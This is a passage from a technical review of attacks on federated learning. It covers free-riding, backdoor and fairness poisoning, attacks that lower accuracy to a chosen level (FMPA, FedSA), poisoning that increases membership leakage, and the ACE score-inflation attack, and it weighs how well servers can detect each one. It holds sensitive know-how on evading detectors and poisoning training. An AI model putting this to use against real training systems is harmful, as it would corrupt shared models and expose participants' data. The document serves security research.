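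Hardware attestation provides stronger evidence. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system with a recorder in a protected area of the device's processor. The recorder logs which steps of the training program run and how the program uses its data, model parameters and gradients. It signs this log together with a number that the server issues for that round, so the client can't reuse an old report.

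On Raspberry Pi 5 boards, Sentinel lengthened training by 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. Every honest client incurs this kind of overhead in every round. The server needed at most about 6 milliseconds to check a report. To reduce such overhead, *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (2021) had proposed that trusted hardware re-check only some of the work.

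Zhang and colleagues found that Sentinel reduced the success of backdoor poisoning to 0%, but they did not test it against free-riders. A client that skipped training should fail Sentinel's check because it would have no valid record to sign. They also suggest adding timestamps from a trusted clock, but did not test this.

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses random audits instead. Each client pays a deposit and publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its data and updates, so it can't change them afterwards. A committee then repeats randomly chosen training steps using secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate jointly on data that none of them can see. The repeated result never matches the client's exactly because the two kinds of computation round numbers differently, so the committee allows differences up to a limit measured in advance on honest training.

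When the committee audited every step, it rejected every reused update and accepted every honest one. Auditing 1% of steps on a small image model with five clients was about 99 times as fast as repeating all of them. At that rate, a bank that skips training for 500 rounds has a 99.3% chance of being audited at least once, while a phone that takes part once has a 1% chance. To deter the phone's owner, the deposit would have to be more than 100 times what skipping the training saves.

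Audits and attestation show that a computation took place, but not that the data were worth training on. A client without data could invent some, train on them as instructed and pass the audit. Lin and colleagues argue that a validation set would expose a client that trains on unrelated data. A client that copies a few real examples many times is a less obvious case. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulated one such client among five. The paper's contribution scores, which the server calculates without validation data, could single out this client, though with some false alarms early in training.

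Some IoT devices are too weak to train a model, so they leave the training to a nearby gateway or a cloud service, which could skip it. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that authenticating a message proves who sent it and that nobody altered it, but not that the sender did the training. Of the 29 systems they reviewed, only three fully supported checking the training itself.

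### What a cheap attack gives away

A free-rider without data can build its update only from what the server has sent it and random numbers. The server can therefore predict much of the fake update, as S2-WEF does. Adding noise makes the prediction less exact, but it can't reproduce the patterns that training on real examples leaves in an update.

A client can produce some of this evidence by doing more work. Recasens and colleagues tested a free-rider that trained only on the canaries. It passed the similarity test, the strongest in their comparison with 100 clients, but the server could still detect it from the canary error. In their set-up with eight clients, training only on the canaries takes 300 example passes per round, 7% of the 4,300 an honest client makes. Training on invented data to pass an audit takes as much computation as honest training, so it would not help a client that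 only wanted to save resources.

A free-rider also gives up influence over the model. Repeating the last change can't plant a backdoor, because it only pushes the model further in the direction it last moved. PoisonedFL shows that an attacker can steer a model without training, but only by ruining it. A free-rider that wants to use the model would avoid that.

STD-DAGMM, FRIDA and S2-WEF all need information about individual clients. Under secure aggregation, the server can't even tell that a client has returned the global model unchanged.

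## Keeping the accuracy of the final model

The fewer ordinary answers an attack has to change, the easier it is for the attacker to keep the final model accurate. Inflating a contribution score requires no wrong answers, and a backdoor requires them only on inputs with the trigger.

Side effects are a bigger problem. The model uses the same parameters for all inputs, so a change meant to affect some inputs can reduce accuracy on others. An attacker who trains a malicious model therefore usually trains it on the main task as well.

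### A loss with two parts

The attacker can combine the two tasks in one loss function:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{main}}(w) + \lambda\, L_{\text{attack}}(w)$$

$L_{\text{main}}$ is the error on ordinary examples with correct labels. $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the model behaves as the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The backdoor objective of Fenaux and colleagues has no $\lambda$, so the balance depends on the ratio of ordinary to triggered examples. With 500 ordinary pictures and 50 triggered ones, the triggered pictures make up one eleventh of the examples.

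The main-task loss and the attack loss conflict when no setting of the parameters makes both low. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, the main-task loss is $(w-2)^2$ and the attack loss is $(w-5)^2$. If the attack loss has weight $\lambda$, the combined loss is lowest at $w = (2+5\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Best value of $w$ | Main-task loss | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.07 | 7.44 |
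| 1 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 4.73 | 7.44 | 0.07 |

Any gain for the attack worsens performance on the main task. This conflict disappears if the attack can change a second parameter $v$ that has no effect on the main task. With an attack loss of $(v-5)^2$, both losses can reach zero for any value of $\lambda$. Some attackers look for similar parameters. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, EAB-FL, which finds the parameters that contribute little to ordinary predictions and changes those.

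In a real network, the conflict can change from step to step. If $g_m$ and $g_a$ are the gradients of the main-task loss and the attack loss, a small training step of size $s$ changes the main-task loss by about

$$-s\left(\lVert g_m\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_m \cdot g_a\right)$$

The main-task loss rises only if the gradients are sufficiently opposed, or if they are slightly opposed and $\lambda$ is large enough. It rises more easily late in training, when $g_m$ is small.

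If an attacker wants the model to label green cars as birds and the test set contains green cars, a successful attack will cause errors on the test set. The attacker can avoid this conflict by using an artificial mark that never appears in ordinary pictures as the trigger. In an undefended CIFAR-10 test by Fenaux and colleagues, one malicious client among 20 achieved a backdoor success rate of 99.6%, and the model's accuracy was 83.0%. With eight malicious clients, the accuracy was 84.6%, so the additional poisoning did not noticeably reduce it.

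Kasyap and colleagues' own attack shows both outcomes. It is meant to make the model treat two groups of people differently. The malicious client minimises its ordinary loss minus $\lambda$ times a measure of unfairness, such as the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. The table shows results for the Adult census records with ten clients and FedAvg. The researchers divided the data among the clients either at random or by a personal attribute.

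| Malicious clients | Random split: accuracy | Random split: gap in points | Split by attribute: accuracy | Split by attribute: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 37.1 | 72.3% | 31.4 |
| One | 72.4% | 44.3 | 59.6% | 59.1 |
| Two | 71.3% | 49.8 | 50.3% | 98.6 |

With the random split, the gap grew by almost 13 points and accuracy did not fall. With the split by attribute, two malicious clients reduced accuracy by 22 points. Kasyap and colleagues attribute this to the uneven data. A gap of 98.6 points also makes high accuracy difficult. The model gives a positive answer to almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other, so it can hardly use any other information about them.

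### How large a drop a server can detect

An attacker that wants to stay unnoticed has to consider what the server can measure, which depends mainly on the number of test examples.

Suppose a server could test a clean model with 90% accuracy and an attacked one with 89%, each on its own random sample. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equally good models, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The standard formula for the size of each sample is

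$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here the result is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0900 + 0.0979)}{0.0001} \approx 14{,}700$$

The sample size rises steeply as the drop gets smaller, because the formula divides by its square.

| Drop from 90% accuracy | Test examples for each model |
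|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 57,700 |
| 1 point | 14,700 |
| 2 points | 3,800 |
| 4 points | 1,000 |
| 15 points | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures. Comparing accuracy on two separate samples of that size would detect a one-point drop only about 64% of the time. With 100 examples, as FLTrust's server collects, the drop would have to be about 15 points to be detected.

The server can detect the difference in accuracy with fewer examples by testing both models on the same ones. Only pictures that exactly one model gets right contribute to the difference. If the clean model alone is right on 2% of the test set and the attacked model alone is right on 1%, the models differ on 3% of examples, and the server needs about 2,300 examples to detect the one-point difference. If they differ on 10%, it needs about 7,800. The saving comes from the overlap in the models' mistakes. If the mistakes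 were unrelated, the models would differ on 18.8% of examples and the server would again need 14,700, although it could use the same ones for both models.

These calculations compare two finished models. They don't show whether an attack caused the difference, because two honest training runs also end with different accuracies when the server picks different clients or training starts from different random values, as it usually does. Suppose final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between one clean run and one attacked run then has a standard deviation of 0.71 points from chance alone, so a true loss of one point is hard to detect. Using more test examples wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same two models more precisely.

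A researcher can repeat the training. By the same formula, about four clean and four attacked runs would be enough in this example, or slightly more because the variation has to be estimated from so few runs. If the standard deviation were one point, the researcher would need about 16 of each.

### No clean model to compare with

An operator usually has one training run and doesn't know whether any clients poisoned it. To train a clean model for comparison, the operator would have to know which clients to leave out. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, argue that the server knows neither the clients' data nor the accuracy that training should reach, so it would have great difficulty detecting a small, deliberate drop in accuracy.

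The model from the previous round is the easiest substitute for one trained without the attack. Comparing it with the current model can reveal a sudden fall in accuracy, but not an attack that slows improvement. If honest training would add 0.3 points per round and the attack reduces this to 0.2, accuracy still rises in every round, but after 50 rounds the model is five points worse than it would have been.

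An earlier release of the model may have been trained on different data, and the same attacker may have poisoned it. A model trained only on the server's own examples has no poisoned updates, but it is normally less accurate than the federated one, so its accuracy is only a low minimum for what the federated model should reach.

A consortium of ten organisations could also train ten more models, each without a different member. If the model clearly improves without one member, that member may be malicious, but it could also have poor data. If two members are malicious, each of these models still includes at least one of them. Random variation between runs also affects all ten comparisons. This method is impractical with millions of phones.

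### Attacks that set the damage in advance

The lack of a baseline gives an attacker a reason to aim for a particular loss of accuracy instead of the largest possible one. Zhang and colleagues imagine a company that makes a competitor's model slightly worse to gain a market advantage.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) had already tried to steer the global model towards one chosen by the attacker. In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, they minimised the distance between the two models, using only updates that the aggregation rule would accept. They did this mainly to force particular wrong answers, such as reading a 9 as an 8. When the attacker did not know the rule, it adjusted its updates based on the global model it received back.

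Zhang and colleagues' attack, FMPA, aims to lower the global model's accuracy to a level the attacker chooses. The attacker first predicts the next global model from the trend in earlier ones. It then trains this predicted model to give wrong answers, while keeping the change in the parameters small, and stops when the model's accuracy on the attacker's own validation data has fallen to the chosen level. The stopping rule, rather than the loss, therefore controls main-task accuracy.

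The attacker then works out which update would turn the global model into this worse one. With plain averaging, $N$ equally weighted clients and $m$ malicious ones, each malicious client sends

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \Delta + \frac{N}{m}\,(w' - \hat{w})$$

where $\Delta$ is the malicious clients' average honest update, $\hat{w}$ is the predicted global model and $w'$ is the worse model. If the prediction for a parameter is 2.0, the worse model has 1.8 and one client in five is malicious, each malicious client lowers its update by $5 \times 0.2 = 1.0$.

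In the tests, 20% of clients were malicious, and the target accuracy losses were 2.5, 5 and 10 percentage points under nine aggregation rules. The table shows how far the actual loss was from the target, in percentage points. DNC is a defence that filters out unusual updates.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Miss at 2.5 points | Miss at 5 points | Miss at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
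| FedAvg | 84.70% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.20% | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.53% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Median | 80.62% | 0.50 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| DNC | 84.15% | 0.58 | 1.21 | 3.29 |

Across all nine rules, 22 of the 27 results were within one point of the target. A loss of 2.5 points from 84.7% would be hard to prove even with a clean model for comparison, since the server would need about 3,500 separate test examples for each model. The updates may be easier to detect, because the version of FMPA with a chosen target omits the step that keeps the maximum-damage version's updates within the range of ordinary ones.

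*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises FMPA because it doesn't guarantee that the model will settle at the target or control how fast it gets there. Its attack, FedSA, uses sliding-mode control, an engineering method for steering systems that are hard to model exactly. The controller defines a path along which the error shrinks at a chosen rate and corrects the system whenever it leaves the path.

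In FedSA, the error $e_t$ is the difference between the parameters of a deliberately worse reference model and those of the current global model. Once the system is on the path,

$$e_t = e_0\, e^{-kt}$$

where $e_0$ is the error at the time it reaches the path and $k$ sets the speed. If $t$ counts rounds, $k = 0.1$ removes 90% of the difference in 23 rounds, and $k = 0.5$ does so in five. A slower attack changes the model less in each round, which makes it less conspicuous. The attacker can also add a constant so that the model settles at a fixed distance from the reference model, and use this to change the target during training.

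Pan and colleagues tested the attack with 50 clients, five of them malicious. They report the average miss as a percentage of the target accuracy, and the last column converts that miss to percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Target accuracy | Average miss, relative to target | Average miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 66% | 60% | 2.18% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | About 66% | 50% | 1.62% | 0.8 |
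| MNIST | About 98% | 90% | 1.62% | 1.5 |
| MNIST | About 98% | 50% | 7.41% | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | About 55% | 45% | 2.64% | 1.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | About 55% | 35% | 1.74% | 0.6 |

These results are fairly accurate for an attacker with a tenth of the clients. But the smallest accuracy loss the attacker aimed for on CIFAR-10 was about six points, so a miss of 1.3 points is about a fifth of the intended loss. With a clean model for comparison, testing each model on about 1,000 examples would be enough to detect a six-point loss.

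FMPA did much worse in these tests than in its original paper. On MNIST with a target of 90%, Pan and colleagues report that every aggregation rule except the median and Multi-Krum detected it, and accuracy stayed close to normal. They used half the original share of malicious clients and different models, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. They also report that FMPA missed the target by up to 5,226 times as much as FedSA, but this ratio becomes very large whenever FedSA lands almost exactly on the target.

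FedSA's mathematical guarantee covers the distance between parameters, not accuracy as the paper's title suggests, so the attacker still has to find out how accurate the model is at a given distance. The proof also assumes that the global model responds smoothly to changes in the malicious update. Krum doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny change can make it select a different client's update. The control formula also includes the changes in other clients' models, which an ordinary client can't see and would have to estimate.

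### Poisoning that increases leakage

A membership-inference attack tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals the diagnosis. The attacker can do this passively, by checking whether the finished model's prediction for the record is correct, since models tend to be more accurate on examples they were trained on.

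*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses poisoning to make the difference clearer. The malicious client computes an update using wrong labels for the records it is curious about. If an honest client has a record with the correct label, training on it counteracts the wrong label and the model continues to answer correctly. If nobody has the record, the model is more likely to learn the wrong answer. The attacker watches which records the model still gets right.

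To hide the poisoned update, the attacker mixes it with an update computed from correctly labelled examples. It chooses the mixture so that the angle between the combined update and any honest one is no larger than the largest angle between two honest updates.

In the main tests, one of ten clients was malicious and tried to identify which of 300 records were in the training data. The reported precision and recall imply that half of them were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows results under FedAvg when clients held similar data and 80% of them took part in each round. Texas100 contains hospital records, STL10 photographs, and FER2013 pictures of faces.

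| Dataset | Correct guesses, passive | Correct guesses, poisoning | Model accuracy, passive | Model accuracy, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 64.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 91.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| STL10 | 61.7% | 90.0% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| FER2013 | 63.0% | 93.3% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

Mo and colleagues report no run without an attack, so the nearest baseline is the passive attack, which doesn't alter training. Compared with it, poisoning lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.9 points and greatly increased the leakage.

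Some of the loss may be due to chance. With Mo and colleagues' own defence, which discards updates that point in unusual directions, the STL10 model reached 53.2% accuracy under the passive attack and 59.4% under poisoning when clients held dissimilar data. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused this six-point gain, so other differences between the runs can probably change accuracy by more than the losses in the table.

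The leakage figures favour the attacker in two ways. They come from the round in which the attacker guessed best, which a real attacker could not identify without knowing the answers, and from tests in which the attacker could see every honest client's update. In a harder test on Texas100, the attacker saw only the updates from its own ten of the 50 clients and guessed correctly for 84.3% of the records.

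### Harm that the average hides

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while accuracy for a small group of users drops sharply. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for 5% of users. Overall accuracy then falls by one point, and detecting that drop takes 14,700 examples per model. If accuracy rises by about one point for everyone else, the average doesn't change.

Kasyap and colleagues' results with a random split are an example of this. Most defences did not prevent the harm. With two malicious clients, the gap between the groups grew from 37.5 to 43.2 points under the trimmed mean, while accuracy stayed at 71.7%. FairFed, an aggregation rule designed to treat groups fairly, did no better than FedAvg. FairTrade, which makes clients balance fairness against accuracy during training, kept the gap to 8.4 points, up from 2.0 without the attack.

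The headline result, an increase in bias of up to 90%, exaggerates the effect. Kasyap and colleagues divide each increase by the gap under attack instead of the original gap. In a test of FairTrade on the KDD dataset, for example, they report a rise from 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points as a 90% increase. The increase of almost 13 points under FedAvg would affect far more people, but they report it as only 25.5%.

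Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, describe the same kind of attacker, which makes its model as unfair as possible under the constraint that accuracy stays within $\varepsilon$ of a normal model's. Their defence reduces the influence of unfair clients. Each client reports a score $F$ between 0 (fair) and 1 (as unfair as possible), and the server weights the client's update in proportion to $\eta - F$, where $\eta$ is slightly above 1.

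Take three clients with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and $\eta = 1.01$. The unfair client's weight is

$$\frac{0.21}{0.91 + 0.91 + 0.21} \approx 10\%$$

instead of a third. If it falsely reported a score of 0, its weight would be 36%, more than that of either honest client. Trivedi and colleagues state openly that they assume honest reports. They also did not test their defence against FairTrade, which they consider the strongest published one for this threat.

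Poisoning can cause hidden harm outside federated learning too. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack that preserves normal performance but makes the model easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs. It also describes a backdoor that makes a model less fair without reducing its overall accuracy.

### Checks beyond average accuracy

Measuring accuracy separately for each group makes concentrated harm much easier to find. In the example above, the server could detect the fall from 90% to 70% by testing each model on only about 60 examples from the affected group. A random sample of 1,200 users would contain about that many.

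However, the server has to know which groups to examine, and the data may not record the attribute that defines them. Accuracy estimates are also less precise for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of a 10,000-example test set has 500 examples, enough to detect a drop of about six percentage points. Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Reducing the risk per group to 0.25% lowers that chance to about 5%, but almost doubles the number of examples needed to detect the same drop.

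An attack can also change the kind of mistakes a model makes within a group without changing its accuracy for that group. Suppose 500 of 1,000 loan applicants in a group are creditworthy, and the model wrongly rejects 50 of them and wrongly accepts 50 of the other 500. An attacked model that wrongly rejects 100 and wrongly accepts none has the same 90% accuracy. The server would have to measure wrong rejections separately to see that they had doubled.

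Researchers also measure how accuracy differs between clients. *FairMean* (2026) presents a defence against changed labels and reports the average accuracy, the variance across honest clients and the lowest accuracy of any honest client. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with 30% of clients poisoned, this lowest accuracy was 56.19% under an earlier fairness method and 60.85% under FairMean. These measures require clean test labels and knowledge of which clients are honest, and an operator has neither by default. A malicious client can also report a false accuracy.

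Variation over rounds is easier to observe, because the server can test every global model on the same examples. Large swings in accuracy may be a sign of an attack, but they also occur in honest training. STAIN-FL estimates swings of two to three points when clients hold dissimilar data. Steady accuracy is not evidence of honest training either, because FedSA moves the model smoothly to its target and keeps it there, so the last rounds can look like ordinary convergence.

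None of these measurements covers leakage. An operator could run a membership-inference attack on its own model, but it would need to know which records the clients trained on to score the guesses.

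## The ACE attack measured against all three goals

Xu and colleagues measured ACE against all three goals in one set of experiments, whereas papers on poisoning usually measure one or two. ACE is designed to raise a client's contribution score, so it is only useful where the server scores its clients and something depends on those scores.

### How servers score clients

Xu and colleagues tested ACE on five methods that calculate scores from the updates, not from what clients report about themselves.

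| Method | What the server measures |
|---|---|
| CFFL | The accuracy of the client's local model on the server's validation set |
| RFFL | The cosine similarity between the client's update and the global change |
| GDR | The same similarity after rescaling all updates to one length, as an estimate of the Shapley value |
| LOO (leave-one-out) | How much worse the global model does on the validation set without the client's update |
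| FedSV | The Shapley value, from the validation loss of every combination of clients |

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The choice of method can change who earns the most. Suppose banks A and B hold similar data, and C holds a small amount of different data. The server tries every combination of their updates and measures how many points of accuracy each one adds.

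| Updates combined | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 10 |
| C alone | 4 |
| A and B | 12 |
| A and C, or B and C | 14 |
| All three | 16 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B 2 points each, because either can replace the other, and gives C 4 points. For the Shapley value, the server imagines the banks joining one at a time and averages each bank's added accuracy over all six possible orders. Bank A adds 10 points when it joins first (two orders), 2 after B alone, 10 after C alone and 2 when it joins last (two orders):

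$$\frac{2 \times 10 + 2 + 10 + 2 \times 2}{6} = 6$$

B also gets 6 and C gets 4. If the banks split a $1 million profit in proportion to their scores, C receives $500,000 under leave-one-out and $250,000 under the Shapley value.

### Predicting the next global change

A malicious client can't see or calculate its own score, so ACE aims for an update close to the new global change, because such an update tends to score well under all five methods. The global change combines what all the clients learned from their data, so it is usually better than an update from one client with poor data.

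The client has to send its update before it can see the new global change, so it predicts the change from earlier ones. A free-rider using delta weights assumes that the last change will repeat. ACE adds a correction for the way the changes themselves are developing:

$$\hat{\Delta}_t = \Delta_{t-1} - H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}_t$ is the predicted global change, $\Delta_{t-1}$ is the previous global change, and $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is how the model's parameters moved between the last two rounds. $H_t$ is an averaged Hessian matrix, which describes how a shift in each parameter affects the gradient for every parameter. Xu and colleagues define an update with the opposite sign, so their equation has a plus where this one has a minus.

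Suppose a parameter's best value is 10 and each round of training covers half the remaining distance. Starting from 0, the parameter moves to 5 and then to 7.5. When it rose by 5, the next change was 2.5 smaller, so $H$ is 0.5. The prediction is

$$2.5 - 0.5 \times 2.5 = 1.25$$

which is exactly the next change. A delta-weights free-rider would send 2.5, twice as much.

The equation is exact only if each global change is the gradient of a single smooth function. Real federated training is less regular because each change averages many small steps on random batches of data, and some servers also adjust the clients' weights from round to round.

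The full Hessian is also too large to compute, since it has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. ACE uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to estimate the product of the Hessian and the last movement without building the matrix. By default, the estimate uses the last three changes in the model and in the global update.

The client needs a fallback for the first few rounds, when it has no history, and for later rounds in which its prediction may be far off. It can't check a prediction in advance, so as a rule of thumb it uses the fallback whenever the correction is larger than the model's last movement. With a single parameter, a correction that large can reverse the predicted direction. The fallback is either to train honestly or to repeat the last global change with some noise. Xu and colleagues used the noisy repeat by default, so the malicious client did no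 training in most of their experiments.

This check was essential in one test, where clients held different amounts of CIFAR-10 data and the server used CFFL. The malicious client rose to second place with the check but stayed last without it. Under RFFL, the check did not change any result.

### Effectiveness

The main experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with ten clients and 60 rounds of training. Xu and colleagues divided the images among the clients in three ways, which were evenly, by size and by class. In the split by size, the smallest CIFAR-10 client had 731 images and the largest had 7,265. In the split by class, each client had images from at least six of the ten classes. The malicious client was the one that scored lowest when all the clients trained honestly.

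Xu and colleagues used two measures. The contribution score is the client's share of all the contributions that the server calculated during training:

$$CS_i = \frac{\sum_t e_i^t}{\sum_j \sum_t e_j^t}$$

where $e_i^t$ is the contribution of client $i$ in round $t$. With ten equal clients, each would score 0.100. The rank gain is the number of places the client climbs because of the attack, so a client that rises from last of ten to first has a rank gain of 9.

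| Method, CIFAR-10 | Split | Score, honest | Score, ACE | Rank gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFFL | Even | 0.099 | 0.105 | 9 |
| CFFL | By size | 0.086 | 0.106 | 8 |
| CFFL | By class | 0.079 | 0.115 | 8 |
| RFFL | Even | 0.096 | 0.192 | 9 |
| RFFL | By size | 0.045 | 0.196 | 9 |
| FedSV | By size | −0.024 | 0.137 | 8 |
| FedSV | By class | −0.392 | 0.119 | 5 |

A negative score means that the client's updates made the model worse on the validation set. In those two cases, a client that should have earned nothing used ACE to get more than an equal share.

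A large gain in rank can bring only a small gain in payment. Under CFFL with an even split, ACE lifted the client from last place to first, but its share of a $1 million profit would have grown only from $99,000 to $105,000. Under RFFL with the split by size, the same gain in rank would have raised its payment from $45,000 to $196,000.

Small gains are also hard to separate from chance. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that scores such as the Shapley value vary with the randomness of training and of the methods used to approximate them.

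Xu and colleagues give one figure for each setting and don't report how much it varied between runs. But the rise under CFFL with an even split also appeared with 20 clients (7%) and with 50 (20%), so it is probably not just noise. Across their tests with 10, 20 and 50 clients, the malicious client reached first place in 14 of 18 settings.

The comparison attacks were delta weights, training on extra rotated, scaled or cropped copies of the client's own pictures, and doubling the length of an honest update. ACE scored highest whenever clients held different data. When the data was split evenly, training on the extra copies sometimes did slightly better.

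The attacker can adapt ACE to the scoring method. If the server uses a validation set, the client can predict two rounds ahead to imitate a client that has trained for longer. If the server uses cosine similarity, the client can enlarge its prediction, because the server compares each update with an average that includes it. Xu and colleagues prove that, when the server uses a weighted average, a large enough factor lets the client outscore any other client it chooses. The practical benefit was small, since multiplying the prediction by 2.5 raised the RFFL score from 0.192 to 0.207 with an even split. A norm bound would limit how far the client can enlarge its prediction, and GDR removes the direct effect on the score by rescaling all updates.

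### Cost

On an RTX 6000 Ada, a powerful workstation GPU, ACE took 0.004 seconds per round for a small image model, while honest training took 1.10 seconds. The table shows how many times longer honest training took in each test with an even split.

| Dataset | FedSV and LOO | CFFL | GDR | RFFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 7 | 16 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 271 | 21 | 86 | 101 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 35 | 13 | 29 | 25 |

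Xu and colleagues don't explain why the saving depends so much on the scoring method. The client made two predictions per round under FedSV and LOO, yet it saved more than under GDR and RFFL, where it made only one.

The even split also favours ACE in this comparison. Honest training takes less time for a client with less data, while prediction time depends on the size of the model. In the split by size, the malicious CIFAR-10 client held 731 pictures instead of 4,000. If training time is proportional to the number of pictures, ACE's time saving falls from a factor of 21 to about 4 under CFFL, and from 271 to about 50 under FedSV.

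ACE reduces computation but not network traffic. If the measured ratios held on the phone in the earlier example, ACE would cut training from 60 seconds to between 0.2 and 8 seconds, and the whole round from 80 seconds to between 20 and 28 seconds.

Memory could be a bigger obstacle on a small device. Xu and colleagues report 42 MB of additional storage for a small image model. With the default settings, L-BFGS keeps six lists of numbers, each with one entry per model parameter. For ResNet-18, the lists would occupy about 268 MB. Xu and colleagues used VGG11 for Tiny ImageNet. The standard version of VGG11 has about 133 million parameters, so its lists would occupy 3.2 GB. A client could keep the lists in ordinary storage between rounds, but would have to read them back for each prediction.

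### Accuracy

Xu and colleagues state that the final model's accuracy under ACE stays within 1% of the highest accuracy in each comparison, but their results show a larger gap in three of 45 combinations of dataset, split and scoring method. All three involve CIFAR-10 with an even split, where ACE fell short of the highest accuracy by 2.64 percentage points under CFFL, 1.74 under GDR and 1.12 under RFFL.

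In the CFFL case, accuracy was 70.44% with ACE, 71.84% without an attack and 73.08% when the malicious client trained on extra copies of its pictures. The goal requires a comparison with the model without an attack, which gives a loss of 1.40 points. The 73.08% figure shows what the client could have added by training more thoroughly.

ACE raised the model's accuracy in 27 of the 45 combinations, by up to 3.75 percentage points compared with no attack. The table shows the change in accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percentage points.

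| Method | Even split | Split by size | Split by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV and LOO | +0.14 | +0.63 | +1.28 |
| CFFL | −1.40 | +1.38 | +2.46 |
| GDR | −0.70 | −0.73 | +2.57 |
| RFFL | −1.06 | −0.13 | −0.30 |

The attack's effect on accuracy depends mostly on the honest update it replaces. When the malicious client has pictures from only six classes, its honest update pulls the model towards those classes, and the attack's prediction, based on everyone's earlier updates, does less harm. When the data is split evenly, the client's 4,000 pictures are as useful as anyone else's, so replacing its honest update means the model loses a tenth of its training data.

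Results for the delta weights attack, which also skips training, support this explanation. With an even split, it lowered accuracy by 1.18 points under CFFL, 0.65 under GDR and 1.09 under RFFL, close to ACE's effect. GDR and RFFL also use the scores to weight the updates, so a client that doubles its score gains influence over the model without adding anything new. This may be why ACE never helped under RFFL on CIFAR-10.

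The attacker can recover some of the accuracy by training honestly whenever it distrusts a prediction. The paper's text and the caption of its table label the two fallbacks in opposite ways, but only the caption's labels match the default results. With those labels, honest training raised accuracy under CFFL with an even split from 70.44% to 71.77%, almost the level without an attack. The score fell only from 0.105 to 0.102, and the client still ranked first. With the split by class, honest training cut the rank gain from 8 to 3 and left accuracy about the same, because the client's own data were poor. Honest fallback rounds also take as much computation as ordinary training, so an attacker may have to give up some of the computation it saves, some of its score or some accuracy.

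An improvement over honest participation doesn't show that the client contributed anything, because the model might have improved just as much if the server had left the client out. Comparing ACE with training on the other nine clients alone would settle the question, but Xu and colleagues did not do this.

### Detectors that did worse than guessing

Xu and colleagues tested five detectors on CIFAR-10, each given the number of malicious clients. With one malicious client among ten, a server that flags a client at random would be right in six of 60 rounds on average. Multi-Krum was right in one. The trimmed mean, adapted to flag the client with the most extreme values, and FABA, which flags the client farthest from the average, were each right in at most one. Sniper, which looks for a large group of similar updates and flags the rest, was right in at most two. FoolsGold never identified the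 malicious client.

Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FABA and Sniper miss ACE because its update lies too close to the average, which is also why outlier tests miss a free-rider's repeated change. FoolsGold detects clients that send similar updates, so it misses a single ACE client acting alone. Several detectors succeeded in only one round. It may have been the first, when the client had no earlier change to copy, but the paper doesn't specify which round it was.

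A detector that is wrong this consistently is still useful. By chance, each of ten similar clients would be nearest to the average in about six of 60 rounds, so a client whose update is nearest in almost every round is worth examining. However, an honest client with large and varied data might also be nearest very often, so this test could flag the best contributor.

The server could also compute the same prediction as ACE and look for a client whose update matches it. Nakamura's S2-WEF does something similar for free-riders who repeat the last change, but ACE was not among the five attacks in its tests. False matches are a risk here too. In one of five runs on census records, S2-WEF wrongly flagged an honest client whose report happened to resemble the simulated free-rider's.

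### Would ACE work on phones?

Xu and colleagues ran no timing tests on a phone or an IoT device, but speed is a smaller obstacle than access to the global model. With the default settings, L-BFGS needs five consecutive global models, including the current one. In the earlier system that selects 1% of 10,000 clients per round, a phone that receives the model only when selected has a one in 100 million chance of holding the previous four models. It could almost never make a prediction or even repeat the last change, so it would usually have to train honestly.

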